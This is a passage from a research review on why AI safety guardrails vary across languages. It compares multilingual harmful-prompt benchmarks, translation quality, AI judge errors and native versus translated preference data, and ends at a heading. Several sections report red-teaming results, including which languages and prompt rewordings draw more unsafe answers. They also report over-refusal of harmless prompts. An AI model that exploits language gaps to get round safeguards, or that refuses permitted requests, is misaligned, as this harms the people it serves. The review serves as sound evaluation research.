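Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate some of these causes with item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of questions from right and wrong answers. Here the students are models, the questions are harmful prompts, and a safe response counts as a right answer.

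The prompts came from MultiJail, which has 315 prompts in English and nine other languages, including Chinese, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The team tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, many of them smaller versions such as GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. It ran each model at up to four randomness settings, which made 61 configurations. Every configuration answered every prompt ten times, and GPT-5.2 scored the resulting 1.9 million responses. Because each model behaves much the same across settings, the sample is closer to 16 models than to 61.

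The formula for the probability of a safe response is:

P(safe) = σ(a[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

| Term | Meaning | Value in English |
|---|---|---|
| a | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | Estimated |
| θ | The model's general level of safety | Estimated |
| δ | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language | 0 |
| β | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English | Estimated |
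| γ | Extra difficulty of the language, for all prompts and models | 0 |
| τ | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language | 0 |

If a = 1, θ = 1 and δ = β = 0, the probability of a safe response in English is σ(1), or 73%. In a language with γ = 0.3, it falls to 67% before τ is included. Native speakers rated the translations in three languages, and τ averaged 0.125 for the good ones and 0.582 for the poor ones. These values lower the probability to 64% and 53%, respectively. At the study's average value of a, 2.72, raising τ from 0.125 to 0.582 would lower the probability from 83% to 58%.

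A harder language (higher γ) and a language in which every prompt is harder (higher τ) would produce the same data, so the formula needs a fixed point. Zhang and colleagues therefore held τ close to zero for the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages. For the other prompts, the method assumes τ is near zero unless the responses clearly indicate otherwise.

This limits what τ can show about translation. If translation made every Bengali prompt a little more formal and less explicit, the effect would be included in γ and look like a property of Bengali. The team's simulations show that a shared shift can also make the method choose fixed prompts poorly. It chose suitable ones when some prompts became harder and others easier, but did worse than random selection when half became harder and none became easier.

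Within that limit, τ improved predictions on held-out data. The researchers held out a fifth of the data and predicted it from the rest. Given one safe and one unsafe response, the full formula assigned the safe one a higher probability 93.9% of the time, compared with 88.7% without τ.

### What mistranslation explains

Better translations had slightly lower values of τ. The correlation between τ and automatic quality scores was about −0.10, so the scores explained about 1% of the variance in τ. The correlation with native speakers' ratings was only −0.01.

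These figures are low partly because serious errors were rare. One speaker each of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated all 945 translations into those languages. They rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable flaws in another 66, so 11% had a problem. A fault that affects only a few prompts can't explain much of the variation across all of them, however badly it distorts those few. Of the 50 prompts with the most extreme values, six had severe mistranslations, about three times as many as chance would predict. One of these mistranslations changed illegal drugs to medicine, and another changed a question about drugging someone's drink to one about secretly drinking it.

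The worst case was MultiJail's prompt about hot-wiring a car, which was mistranslated into Bengali as a question about warming a car. The Bengali prompt had a τ of 8.2, and only 43% of responses to it counted as safe. Some of the rest may have been harmless answers to the question about warming a car.

But the same prompt had a τ of 7.9 in Thai and 5.0 in Italian, and the Thai version isn't among the six severe mistranslations. One possible reason is that the English verb "hot-wire" suggests theft, while other languages may need a more neutral description. Such a translation can be accurate and still remove the word that would have triggered a refusal.

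The hot-wiring prompt also affects a broader finding. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gaps cluster in physical harms such as theft and weapons, and that gaps are smaller for abstract harms such as discrimination. Among the 100 highest values of τ, the 18 for theft average 4.0. But at least seven of these are for versions of the hot-wiring prompt, and without those seven the average would be about 2.1, slightly below the average for discrimination. The average for weapons, 2.7, doesn't depend on that prompt.

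Thirty of the 50 extreme cases had received a perfect translation rating, and the native speakers identified a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of these. Some prompts mentioned the FBI or American social security numbers, and a reader in Bangladesh may not see why such a request is dangerous. The sample is small, and the study does not explain the other 18 cases.

Some of the original English prompts were also unsuitable. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or open to a harmless reading, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. Because the test counts any refusal as safe, a model that over-refuses in Korean scores better on these prompts.

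### Models that are least safe in English

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. The Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali, while the GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. With one configuration per model, English was least safe for six of the 16 models, a similar proportion. On XSafety, English was least safe for 22 of 53 configurations, but that group included more GPT configurations and fewer Grok ones.

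Translation could produce this reversal if English prompts become milder when translated. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely because every model received the same translations, yet only some model families were less safe in English. That rules out translation as the only cause, but the same milder prompt could still affect two models differently, since one may refuse it anyway while the other is sensitive to the exact wording.

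Comparing refusals on English and translated prompts can't show by itself whether safety training transfers well, because the direction of the difference varies by model and its size depends partly on how accurately the prompts were translated.

### Literal and culturally adapted prompts

*Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts* (Choi, Lim and Kim, 2026) tested whether literal translations make models look safer than they are by keeping a foreign setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned the same English prompts into 500 literal translations and 500 culturally adapted versions in each of Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer. For the adapted versions, it kept the intent of the request and replaced the details with local ones from news reports, laws and online communities. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered the prompts.

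GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer broke the policy for the prompt's harm category. It also scored the prompts out of 5 for plausibility, out of 5 for fit to the category, and out of 3 for cultural depth. Each cell shows the result for literal prompts, then for adapted ones.

| Language | Unsafe-response rate | Plausibility | Category fit | Cultural depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 29.1%, 38.2% | 4.22, 4.80 | 4.17, 4.62 | 0.04, 1.74 |
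| Japanese | 25.9%, 33.8% | 2.84, 4.37 | 3.24, 4.61 | 0.42, 1.89 |
| Thai | 36.0%, 47.8% | 3.08, 4.26 | 4.17, 4.31 | 0.07, 1.40 |
| Khmer | 51.6%, 60.1% | 4.49, 4.88 | 4.32, 4.80 | 0.15, 2.51 |

The adapted prompts produced a higher rate of unsafe answers than literal translations in all 16 combinations of model and language, by an average of 9.3 percentage points. The rate was also higher in 44 of the 48 combinations of language and harm category. Choi, Lim and Kim conclude that literal translation systematically underestimates risk.

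The consistency is impressive, but besides changing the cultural setting, adaptation made the prompts more plausible and closer to the harm category. If a literally translated prompt hardly expresses the harm it is meant to test, a model can answer it without breaking the policy, and the answer is recorded as safe.

Poor literal prompts probably explain the two largest increases in the unsafe-response rate in Japanese. For sexual content, the literal prompts scored only 1.43 out of 5 for category fit, compared with 4.83 for the adapted ones, and the unsafe-response rate was 20.0 points higher with the adapted prompts. For toxic language, the fit rose from 0.56 to 4.25 and the rate by 14.1 points. In Korean, however, the rate for bias and hate rose by 20.8 points although the fit changed only from 4.26 to 4.55, so poor literal prompts can't account for every increase.

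Cultural depth doesn't predict the differences between languages either. Khmer gained the most depth and had the second-smallest increase in unsafe answers, while Thai gained the least depth and had the largest increase. This is weak evidence because it covers only four languages, but a clear effect of local detail should have produced the opposite order.

The study also relied mostly on models. The researchers describe an expert review of the adapted prompts for naturalness and intent, but not of the literal ones, and they report no human check of GPT-4.1's verdicts. The results support using adapted prompts, which revealed failures that the literal ones missed, but they don't show how much of the 9.3 points comes from culture.

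### Smaller effects in four African languages

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) built *LoDNA* by translating an English set of harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili with Google Translate. Native speakers corrected the translations to make the literal set, then rewrote them for local readers to make the localized set.

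Judges are unreliable in these languages, so the team examined the models' internal representations instead. In English, it subtracted the average representation of safe prompts from that of harmful ones. The result is a direction r_en that other research has linked to refusal. The team did the same in each African language to get a direction r_L, then calculated how much of the English signal remained:

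retained share = 100 × (r_L · r_en) / (r_en · r_en)

Harmful prompts in other languages moved the models much less far along the English refusal direction than harmful English prompts did. In a middle layer of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the movement was below 10% of that in English for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and sometimes negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, with 27.3% for literal prompts and 27.7% for localized ones.

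Localization lowered the share in 10 of the 12 combinations, but never by more than about three points. These drops are small compared with the drop from English to either version. For these models, a test with literal prompts would reveal most of the problem.

The estimated probability that a model would produce one of several standard refusal phrases was also about the same, 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localized ones. Models could refuse in other words, so these figures don't show how often they complied. They also often repeated the prompt, switched languages or produced garbled text. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that such failures can lower the measured probability of refusal, and that how models split Amharic text into tokens may distort the internal measurements.

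### Separating language from setting

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) was designed to separate the effect of a prompt's language from the effect of its setting. The benchmark, by Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, has 1,235 harmful prompts about national security and public safety. The 670 that refer to particular places or institutions have four versions, in English or Korean and with an American or Korean setting. The other 565 have only an English and a Korean version. Native Korean speakers translated and adapted the prompts, and the project prohibited AI tools for this work.

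The researchers scored answers from 14 models for harm on a scale from 0 to 100, giving more weight to the most dangerous information. Changing the language from English to Korean lowered the harm score by about 10 points on average, and changing the setting from American to Korean lowered it by about 4. When the prompts had no local references, the Korean versions scored lower than the English ones for 12 of the 14 models. The lower scores with a Korean setting contrast with the paired test by Choi, Lim and Kim, in which culturally adapted Korean prompts produced more unsafe answers than literal translations.

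The way people wrote the prompts explains part of the language effect. Red-teamers had repeatedly refined them in English against mostly American models, so the prompts depended on details of wording that translation could change. To check this, Lee and colleagues reduced every prompt to a plain request of one or two sentences and measured how often models complied. On these requests, the average language effect almost disappeared, with compliance only 0.9 points lower in Korean.

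That average combines opposite results from two groups of models. Compliance was still 4.5 points lower in Korean for the five closed models, but 6.0 points higher for the five open models from outside Korea. These open models therefore looked safer in Korean on the elaborate prompts and less safe on the plain ones. A developer who tested them only with translations of carefully refined English prompts would have wrongly concluded that English needed more safety training than Korean.

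Models were less harmful partly because they were more cautious overall in Korean. They also refused more of the harmless comparison prompts in Korean, in some cases about twice as many as in English. But refusal doesn't explain the whole difference, because the substantive answers of 12 of the 14 models were still less harmful in Korean.

In two of the Korean models, the effect of language also depended on the setting. Switching to Korean lowered K-EXAONE's harm score by 7.7 points less in a Korean setting than in an American one, and Kanana 2's by 7.0 points less. For such models, the effect of language measured by literally translating an American scenario is a poor estimate of its effect in a Korean scenario.

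The different results for adapted prompts need not conflict. *ROK-FORTRESS* kept the structure of each prompt and replaced its American references with comparable Korean ones. Choi, Lim and Kim rebuilt the request around local material and tested smaller models. Both procedures can be called "cultural adaptation", but a result for one may not apply to the other.

### Prompts written for each country

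Translated English prompts miss some harms that are specific to one country. In South Korea, for example, criminals have developed frauds around *jeonse*, a system in which tenants pay a large deposit in place of monthly rent. To cover such cases, *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used models to search for harms specific to each of ten countries and write prompts in that country's main language. Two native speakers per country then selected the best candidates, leaving 450 harmful prompts for each country.

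Averaged across ten leading models, the unsafe-response rate ranged from 34.5% on the American prompts to 57.0% on those for the United Arab Emirates. Rates varied far more between models, from 2.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 98.8% for Mistral Large 3. The country figures can't isolate the effect of language, because each country has one language and its own prompts. The Arabic prompts might be harder, or the models might be worse at handling either Arabic or harms specific to the Emirates. The benchmark also keeps only prompts that had worked on three other models, which raises the rates.

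Another 1,000 local prompts test whether models can identify a detail that would cause offence or legal trouble in an otherwise harmless request, rather than whether they refuse. One such detail is throwing away bread in Türkiye, where many people consider this disrespectful. The models identified the problem 83.2% of the time when a short question centred on it, but only 49.9% when it was a minor detail in a longer task. Even an accurate translation of an English safety set would miss this weakness, because the English prompts contain no such details.

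*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contains 45,000 items in 12 languages, some translated, some adapted and some found on native-language websites. In samples of the adapted items, 71% of the first machine versions in Bengali and 36% in Malay had errors. After a model had criticized and revised the translations and people had corrected them, the rates fell to 12% and 3%.

*LinguaSafe* could show whether models do worse on native items than on translated ones, but its main results can't answer that question because they combine all three sources. They give another example of a misleading safety score, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed safer in Arabic and Thai than in English but also over-refused more in those languages.

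### Harmless answers that are not refusals

An incomprehensible answer lowers the unsafe-response rate as much as a refusal does. Suppose a model refuses 70 of 100 harmful prompts in English and answers the other 30 harmfully. When the same prompts are translated into Igbo, it refuses 30 and gives 25 harmful answers and 45 incomprehensible ones. Its unsafe-response rate falls from 30% to 25%. If the incomprehensible answers are excluded, the rate rises to 25 out of 55, or 45%.

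Choi, Kim and colleagues counted irrelevant and incoherent replies separately. The ten leading models produced almost none. Among 27 models developed for particular countries, those with fewer unsafe answers tended to have more irrelevant or incoherent ones (a correlation of −0.81). Some of that correlation is automatic, because an answer can't fall into both groups. But of the seven country-specific models with unsafe-response rates below 35%, four gave more irrelevant or incoherent replies than real refusals. The French-English model CroissantLLM had an unsafe-response rate of only 8.0%, yet scored near chance on a general knowledge test.

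Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, studied the problem in models that can open web pages. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with a link to a relevant page, in English and six other languages. Each model first decided whether to open the page, then wrote an answer. On average, the models opened the page for 46.9% of the English requests and 67.4% of the translated ones.

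The table covers the answers that models wrote after opening the page. The other languages in the table are Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. An AI judge sorted a sample of the non-harmful answers into real refusals and other kinds of answers.

| Models | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, other languages | Real refusals among non-harmful answers, English | Real refusals among non-harmful answers, other languages |
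|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 3–14 billion parameters | 64.3% | 52.7% | 70.1% | 23.3–43.6% |
| Open, 27–31 billion parameters | 56.0% | 62.8% | 72.9% | 55.2–81.2% |
| Closed | 46.5% | 60.7% | 90.9% | 65.6–88.2% |

The smallest models gave fewer harmful answers outside English, and a separate test suggests that this was because they often did not understand the requests. When asked to summarize the goal of each request in English, they succeeded for 99.2% of the English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the four other languages. After leaving out requests about copyrighted text, Nawal and colleagues found that the share of harmful answers rose from 67.9% in English to 71.0% in the other languages for requests the models had understood, and fell from 63.8% to 53.7% for those they had not.

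Models could also fail at writing the answer. In another experiment, the request stayed in English, but the models had to answer in the language of a translated page. Among the small models' non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi, 40.0% were real refusals, and another 51.5% either blamed a language difficulty or failed to give a usable answer. In Igbo and Swahili, 17.9% were real refusals and 79.2% fell into the second group. Some vague answers may have been deliberate attempts to withhold help. Without them, the 51.5% falls to 34.5% and the 79.2% to 62.5%. No person checked the judge's categories, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

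Incomprehension matters much less for stronger models. In the larger open models and the closed models, refusals were the biggest group of non-harmful answers in every language. Zhang and colleagues looked for incomprehension in Grok's responses because it might have explained why Grok seemed safer in Bengali than in English. They found it in 2.2% of responses, and removing these changed the unsafe-response rates by less than one percentage point. However, they counted any engagement with the content as comprehension, so they would have missed some of the vague or mistaken answers that Nawal and colleagues counted as failures.

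The web-page experiment also offers a rare check on how much of a safety gap comes from translation. Models opened the page 27.5 percentage points more often in Igbo than in English. When the researchers kept only translations that AI judges rated faithful under the strictest available standard, the gap was 23.3 points. Bad translation may have added a few points, but most of the gap remained. The researchers couldn't find suitable native speakers to confirm the AI judges' ratings.

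### Disagreement between judges and people

Errors by the AI judge can create a difference between languages even if the model behaves identically in both. Let p be the true share of unsafe answers, s the share of these that the judge catches, and f the share of safe answers it wrongly calls unsafe. The measured rate is then

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the true rate, p, is 10% in both English and Bengali, and the judge's sensitivity, s, is 90% in both. If the judge's false-positive rate, f, is 2% in English, the measured rate is 10.8%. If f is 8% in Bengali because the judge misreads some answers, the measured rate there is 16.2%. The test would show a gap of 5.4 points even though the true rates are equal.

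Three of the studies checked their judges against people:

| Study | Judge | Responses checked | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 300 in ten languages, by two evaluators | 93.2% and 96.6% |
| Choi, Kim and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 700 from seven countries | 82.9% |
| Nawal and colleagues | GPT-4o | 400 each in English, Chinese and Hindi | 85%, 81% and 78% |

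The figures aren't directly comparable. For example, Nawal and colleagues counted only exact matches on a five-point scale, while the first row concerns a choice between safe and unsafe. Their lower agreement in Hindi than in English is still a warning, because they used the same judge and scale for both. They had no native speakers to check the harm labels for Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, where the models' answers were hardest to interpret.

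The high agreement in the first row also depends on who read the answers. Native speakers evaluated the Chinese, Thai and Bengali responses, while the evaluators used Google Translate for the other six languages. Average Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.75 for the three languages read by native speakers and 0.91 for the six read through Google Translate. With only 30 responses per language, the difference could be due to chance. But translation into English may also remove ambiguities that would have led a native speaker to disagree with the judge.

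A judge chosen for its accuracy on English data can be less accurate in another language. For *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee and colleagues compared 2,024 panels of three AI judges with human labels. The best panel on the original English prompts had an F1 score of 0.882 there, but only 0.754 on the Korean prompts with a Korean setting. The team instead used a panel that scored between 0.783 and 0.864 on all four versions of the prompts.

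## Natively collected feedback compared with translated data

Preference data can be native in three ways: speakers of the language wrote the prompts, the responses were produced in that language rather than translated into it, or speakers of the language judged the responses. Many datasets described as native qualify in only one or two of them.

*M-Prometheus* (Pombal, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) trains AI judges on "natively" multilingual data for which Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the prompts, responses and judgments. The data was not translated, but no speakers of the languages helped produce it. Papers can also disagree about whether a dataset is native or translated. Pombal and colleagues describe the MM-Eval test as mostly native-speaker data, while Whitehouse and colleagues list its prompts as translated.

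### Separating the text from the judgments

A comparison between a translated English dataset and one collected from speakers changes the text and the judgments together. To separate their effects, a developer would need four versions of the training data:

| | Judgments carried over from English | Judgments by native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Translated text | Translate an English pair and keep its label | Translate an English pair and have speakers label it again |
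| Text written in the language | Translate the pair into English, have English speakers label it, and apply that label to the original | Have speakers label the pair as written |

All four versions of the training data should have the same number of pairs, and the test should come from speakers of the language. Suppose reward models trained on translated text agree with speakers on 70% of test pairs when the labels came from English and on 74% when speakers supplied them. For models trained on text originally written in the language, the figures are 73% and 81%. Speakers' labels then add 4 points for translated text and 8 for native text, perhaps because speakers respond to differences in tone that translation removes. Comparing only the 70% with the 81% wouldn't show how much of the gain came from the labels.

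The comparison also needs to control for topic, because prompts from native speakers of the target language cover different topics than English prompts. Translating the native speakers' preference pairs into English and back would add translation artifacts while keeping the topics the same.

Native speakers' first choices on M-RewardBench suggest that relabelling translated pairs would probably change only a minority of labels, mostly on safety. *MuRating* (2025), a method for rating the quality of web text in many languages, likewise assumes that the better of two English texts is still better after translation, since a small change in tone can alter a text's absolute score without reversing the order of the pair. This assumption is safer when one answer is good and the other is bad than when both are good.

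No experiment described below includes all four versions.

### Preferences about cultural questions

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) reports that a modest amount of native preference data improved models' answers to cultural questions more than larger generic datasets did. The generic datasets were translated from OpenOrca and UltraFeedback, two synthetic English preference sets.

CARE contains 3,490 questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, with 31,700 rated responses. One question is whether 40 yuan is a bad gift, since the Chinese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death". Most questions came from existing collections written by speakers of these languages, chiefly Aya. Speakers wrote about 650 more on social norms and everyday knowledge, and the team translated about 170 by hand from English. Nine models answered each question, native speakers rated the answers from 1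 to 10, and the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers became a preference pair.

The team trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with DPO and tested them on 150 held-out questions per culture. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10 against a human-written reference. The table gives averages over the four models. MAPO ranks a model's own answers automatically, here using a translation model, so it used CARE's questions but not its human ratings.

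| Training data | Arabic | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.84 | 5.27 | 3.46 |
| Translated UltraFeedback | 4.18 | 5.35 | Not tested |
| Translated OpenOrca | 3.99 | 5.11 | 3.25 |
| CARE questions ranked by MAPO | 4.25 | 5.58 | 3.55 |
| CARE with native ratings | 4.29 | 5.75 | 3.68 |

CARE with native ratings beat both translated datasets in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language. Guo and colleagues describe these generic datasets as 3 to 17 times larger than CARE, which is true in Arabic and Japanese but not in Chinese. The native data had its largest advantage in Chinese, where the sizes were similar, with 1,700 and 2,000 pairs in the translated sets and 1,513 training questions in CARE.

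The datasets differ in subject matter as well as in text and judge. UltraFeedback and OpenOrca cover general helpfulness, whereas CARE's training questions came from the same sources as its test questions. A model trained on CARE could improve on this test simply because its training included cultural questions. Even so, training on translated UltraFeedback produced about three quarters of CARE's gain in Arabic.

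The MAPO results suggest that the questions accounted for much of the improvement. Across all three languages, MAPO achieved about 70% of the gain that native ratings produced. The remaining 30% doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the two methods also trained on different responses.

Another experiment varied the topic while keeping the language and the source of the ratings the same. Llama 3.1 8B started at 3.78 on questions about Chinese culture. Training on 675 Chinese-language pairs about Chinese culture raised its score to 4.87, and training on the same number of pairs about other cultures raised it to 4.69. The topic mattered much more in Arabic, where the score started at 3.30, rose to 3.51 with pairs about Arab culture, and fell to 2.98 with pairs about other cultures.

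### Native and translated instructions

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) made a more controlled comparison in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, though they used instructions paired with answers rather than preference data. They fine-tuned eight models on Aya examples that speakers had written in Spanish, Russian or Chinese, or on the same number of English Aya examples translated into that language. They made one translated version with Cohere's Command R and another with Google Translate.

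The table averages the four models with at least 7 billion parameters.

| Test | Origin of the test | Native data | Command R translation | Google translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA, questions about articles in Russian | Speakers | 33.3 | 32.6 | 28.9 |
| CMMLU, exam questions in Chinese | Chinese sources | 58.0 | 55.8 | 55.3 |
| XQuAD, exact answers from a passage | Human translation | 29.8 | 22.3 | 21.0 |
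| MGSM, school mathematics | Human translation | 33.9 | 32.5 | 34.5 |
| MMLU, general exam questions | ChatGPT translation | 49.2 | 48.4 | 48.2 |
| Open-ended questions, scored out of 250 by GPT-4 Turbo | Human translation | 194.9 | 141.6 | 138.9 |

Native data had an advantage on tests written in the language, while the choice of data mattered little on translated mathematics and exam questions.

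But whether a test is native or translated can't be the whole explanation, because the two largest gaps were on translated tests that require written answers. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend both native tests and tests that require writing. The open-ended result is also fragile. Native data had no clear advantage on questions that came from speakers. On the translated questions, it had only a slight advantage when Command R+ judged the answers, and only for the larger models. Each set had only 50 questions per language, and no person scored the answers.

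To find out whether bad translation or missing local knowledge caused the gap, the team translated the native Chinese data into English and back. On CMMLU, models trained on this round-trip data beat those trained on translated English data in all ten comparisons. Across the four models in the table, training on native data gave scores 2.5 points higher on average than training on translated English data. Translating the native data twice lowered the average by 1.1 points, but it stayed 1.4 points above the average for translated English data, probably because the round-trip data kept its Chinese subject matter. Content therefore mattered at least as much as translation damage on this test, which asks about China. In Russian, with only 423 training examples, models trained on round-trip data did better in just six of ten comparisons.

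Fine-tuning with a learning rate a hundred times lower narrowed the CMMLU gap between native and translated training to within 0.2 points. The lower rate may have reduced the effect of any training data, since the scores also converged on XQuAD.

### Later comparisons with text generated in the language

More recently, Pombal and colleagues compared translated data with data that Claude generated directly in each language, using both to train Qwen2.5 7B as a judge in three languages other than English.

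| Test of the judge | Before training | Translated data | Data generated in the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Eval accuracy | 66.1% | 62.8% | 64.8% |
| M-RewardBench accuracy | 78.0% | 78.2% | 76.9% |
| Correlation with human rankings of literary translations | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Win rate of answers the judge picked from 30 candidates | 55.9% | 66.5% | 68.7% |

Translated data did better on M-RewardBench, which is itself a translation, and worse on the other three tests. Differences of about two points are too small to support Pombal and colleagues' claim that natively multilingual data is crucial, especially since both versions did worse than the untrained model on MM-Eval. The generated data was most clearly better for judging literary translation. If the translated set came from the English data the project built on, which GPT-4 wrote, then the data's author changed along with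 its language.

*Kakugo* (2026), which presents a method for training small models in low-resource languages, compared equal amounts of translated and generated text and found neither consistently better. Translated data gave higher scores in reading comprehension (41.6 against 39.8) and translation into English (32.8 against 29.9), while generated data gave a higher score in topic classification (65.6 against 62.2). The original model outperformed both trained versions on all three tests.

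Standard tests may also favour translated data because the two overlap in subject matter. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which presents a collection of web text translated into 36 languages, compared test questions with its translated documents and with ordinary web documents in each language. For most tests, the documents closest in meaning to the questions were more often translations than ordinary web documents. The paper warns that this overlap may explain part of the gains from training on its data.

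### Harmful prompts written by speakers

In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) built a dataset, Aya Red-teaming, of 7,419 harmful prompts from paid native speakers of eight languages, including Hindi, Serbian and Filipino. The annotators marked each harm as global if people anywhere would recognize it, or local if understanding it requires knowledge of a culture or its history. One local prompt in Filipino asks why the Badjao, an indigenous people, shouldn't receive an education. Local harms made up 34% of the set, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

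The preference data built from these prompts was less native, because speakers supplied the original requests but none of the preferences. The team took 100 prompts per language and had a model rephrase them to produce more. Two models then answered the prompts, and GPT-4 chose the better answer.

After training an 8-billion-parameter Aya model in six languages, the team asked native speakers to label a sample of answers as harmful or harmless and compared their labels with GPT-4's.

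| Model | Harmful according to GPT-4 | Harmful according to speakers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 30.8% | 56.7% | 66.8% |
| Fine-tuned on preferred answers | 11.2% | 25.6% | 81.8% |
| DPO only | 22.3% | 38.3% | 75.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 14.4% | 30.5% | 79.7% |

Aakanksha and colleagues describe the agreement between GPT-4 and the speakers as high. Both ranked the four models in the same order, so GPT-4 was an adequate judge for choosing between training methods. But the speakers found about twice as many harmful answers as GPT-4 did. Because GPT-4 also labelled the training pairs, the training didn't reflect the speakers' apparently stricter standard.

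In another experiment, the team varied the type of harm in the training prompts. GPT-4 judged the answers, again after fine-tuning and DPO.

| Safety prompts used in training | Harmful answers to local prompts | Harmful answers to global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on local prompts worked best even for global harms, which is a reason to collect local prompts. But the differences were smaller with fine-tuning alone, and it is unclear why adding global prompts would make the model worse. All three versions started from prompts that speakers had written, so the experiment doesn't show whether translated English prompts would have done as well.

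### Larger collections from speakers

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released 40,476 preference pairs, including 8,063 in 13 languages other than English. The prompts came from people's real conversations with ChatGPT, and 17 models generated the responses. Three to five fluent annotators compared each pair. Chinese makes up 30% of the non-English pairs, while Indonesian makes up 2%, or about 170 pairs.

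A reward model trained on the multilingual pairs scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, against 79.9% for one trained on the English pairs. On JudgeBench, the English-trained model scored higher, at 73.7% against 69.4%. Both tests are in English, so these results can't show which data would serve Korean or Polish speakers better. The multilingual model's advantage on RM-Bench came from pairs in which the worse answer was longer or more heavily formatted, because length affected its scores less. Different companies supplied the annotators for the two sets of pairs, and the annotators' habits could explain this difference as well as language could. Wang and colleagues did not train a reward model on translated pairs.

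*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger collection, which the French government runs through a public website. Visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. By February 2026, the site had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, with about 89% of the data in French. Few open datasets come closer to being native in all three senses, because the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, and fewer than 6% of prompts used the site's suggestions.

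Developers can't train on all of this data because the licence restricts responses from proprietary models, and from some open ones, to analysis and evaluation. Ties and missing votes further reduce the usable total. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which analyses how formatting, length and vocabulary affect the votes, used 137,293 decisive French votes from a release with about 208,000 reactions.

### Problems with native collection

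Native speakers who give feedback may not be representative of everyone who speaks their language. The main annotators for CARE were two Chinese, two Arabic and five Japanese speakers, who prepared the questions and rated the answers. The Chinese and Arabic speakers were university students, and the Japanese speakers had lived abroad. Compar:IA has far more participants, but they choose to take part, and nearly a third of the prompts concern science or education. A national digital-skills programme was expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students during 2026. Visitors don't need an account, so the organizers can't confirm that a voter is a native speaker.

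Native speakers may also lack the knowledge a question requires. Guo and colleagues asked annotators whether they knew the answers without looking them up. Annotators said they did for 87% to 100% of questions about social norms and everyday knowledge, but for only 20% of Arabic questions about proverbs, slang and language, and 17% of Japanese questions about cultural entities. To judge answers to such questions, native speakers need careful research as well as background knowledge.

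High agreement between annotators can result from leaving out difficult cases. CARE excludes highly controversial topics, which helps explain its Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 to 0.92. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments of each pair and removed the pair if even those differed widely. This filtering removes careless answers, but also real differences in taste.

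In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses that expressed different values, such as a religious and a secular reply to someone who is grieving. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the English answers of 21 language models matched only 41% of those preferences.

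The set of responses shown to annotators can therefore hide what speakers want, because nobody can choose a religious response if all the candidates are secular. With random sampling, a set of four responses included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons from annotators in the same five countries, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. A developer who collects native judgments on four near-identical answers would miss most of the variation in what speakers want.

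Natively collected feedback often reflects English assumptions in the instructions given to annotators. HelpSteer3's multilingual annotators had to justify their choices in English. The writers of Aya Red-teaming prompts worked from a supplied list of harm categories, so harms outside the list were less likely to appear. One of the published Spanish examples concerns Tide Pods, an American detergent. The Hindi writers used the Latin alphabet, as many people do online, but Aakanksha and colleagues removed this feature by converting the prompts with Google's transliteration tool before using them.

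Annotators may also ask a chatbot which answer is better. Wang and colleagues allowed internet searches but banned AI tools, as Lee and colleagues did for *ROK-FORTRESS*. Researchers can't tell from a ban alone how many annotators followed it, and a copied AI verdict is hard to distinguish from a human one. Data containing copied verdicts would cost as much as human feedback but include the AI judge's biases.

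### The case for translation

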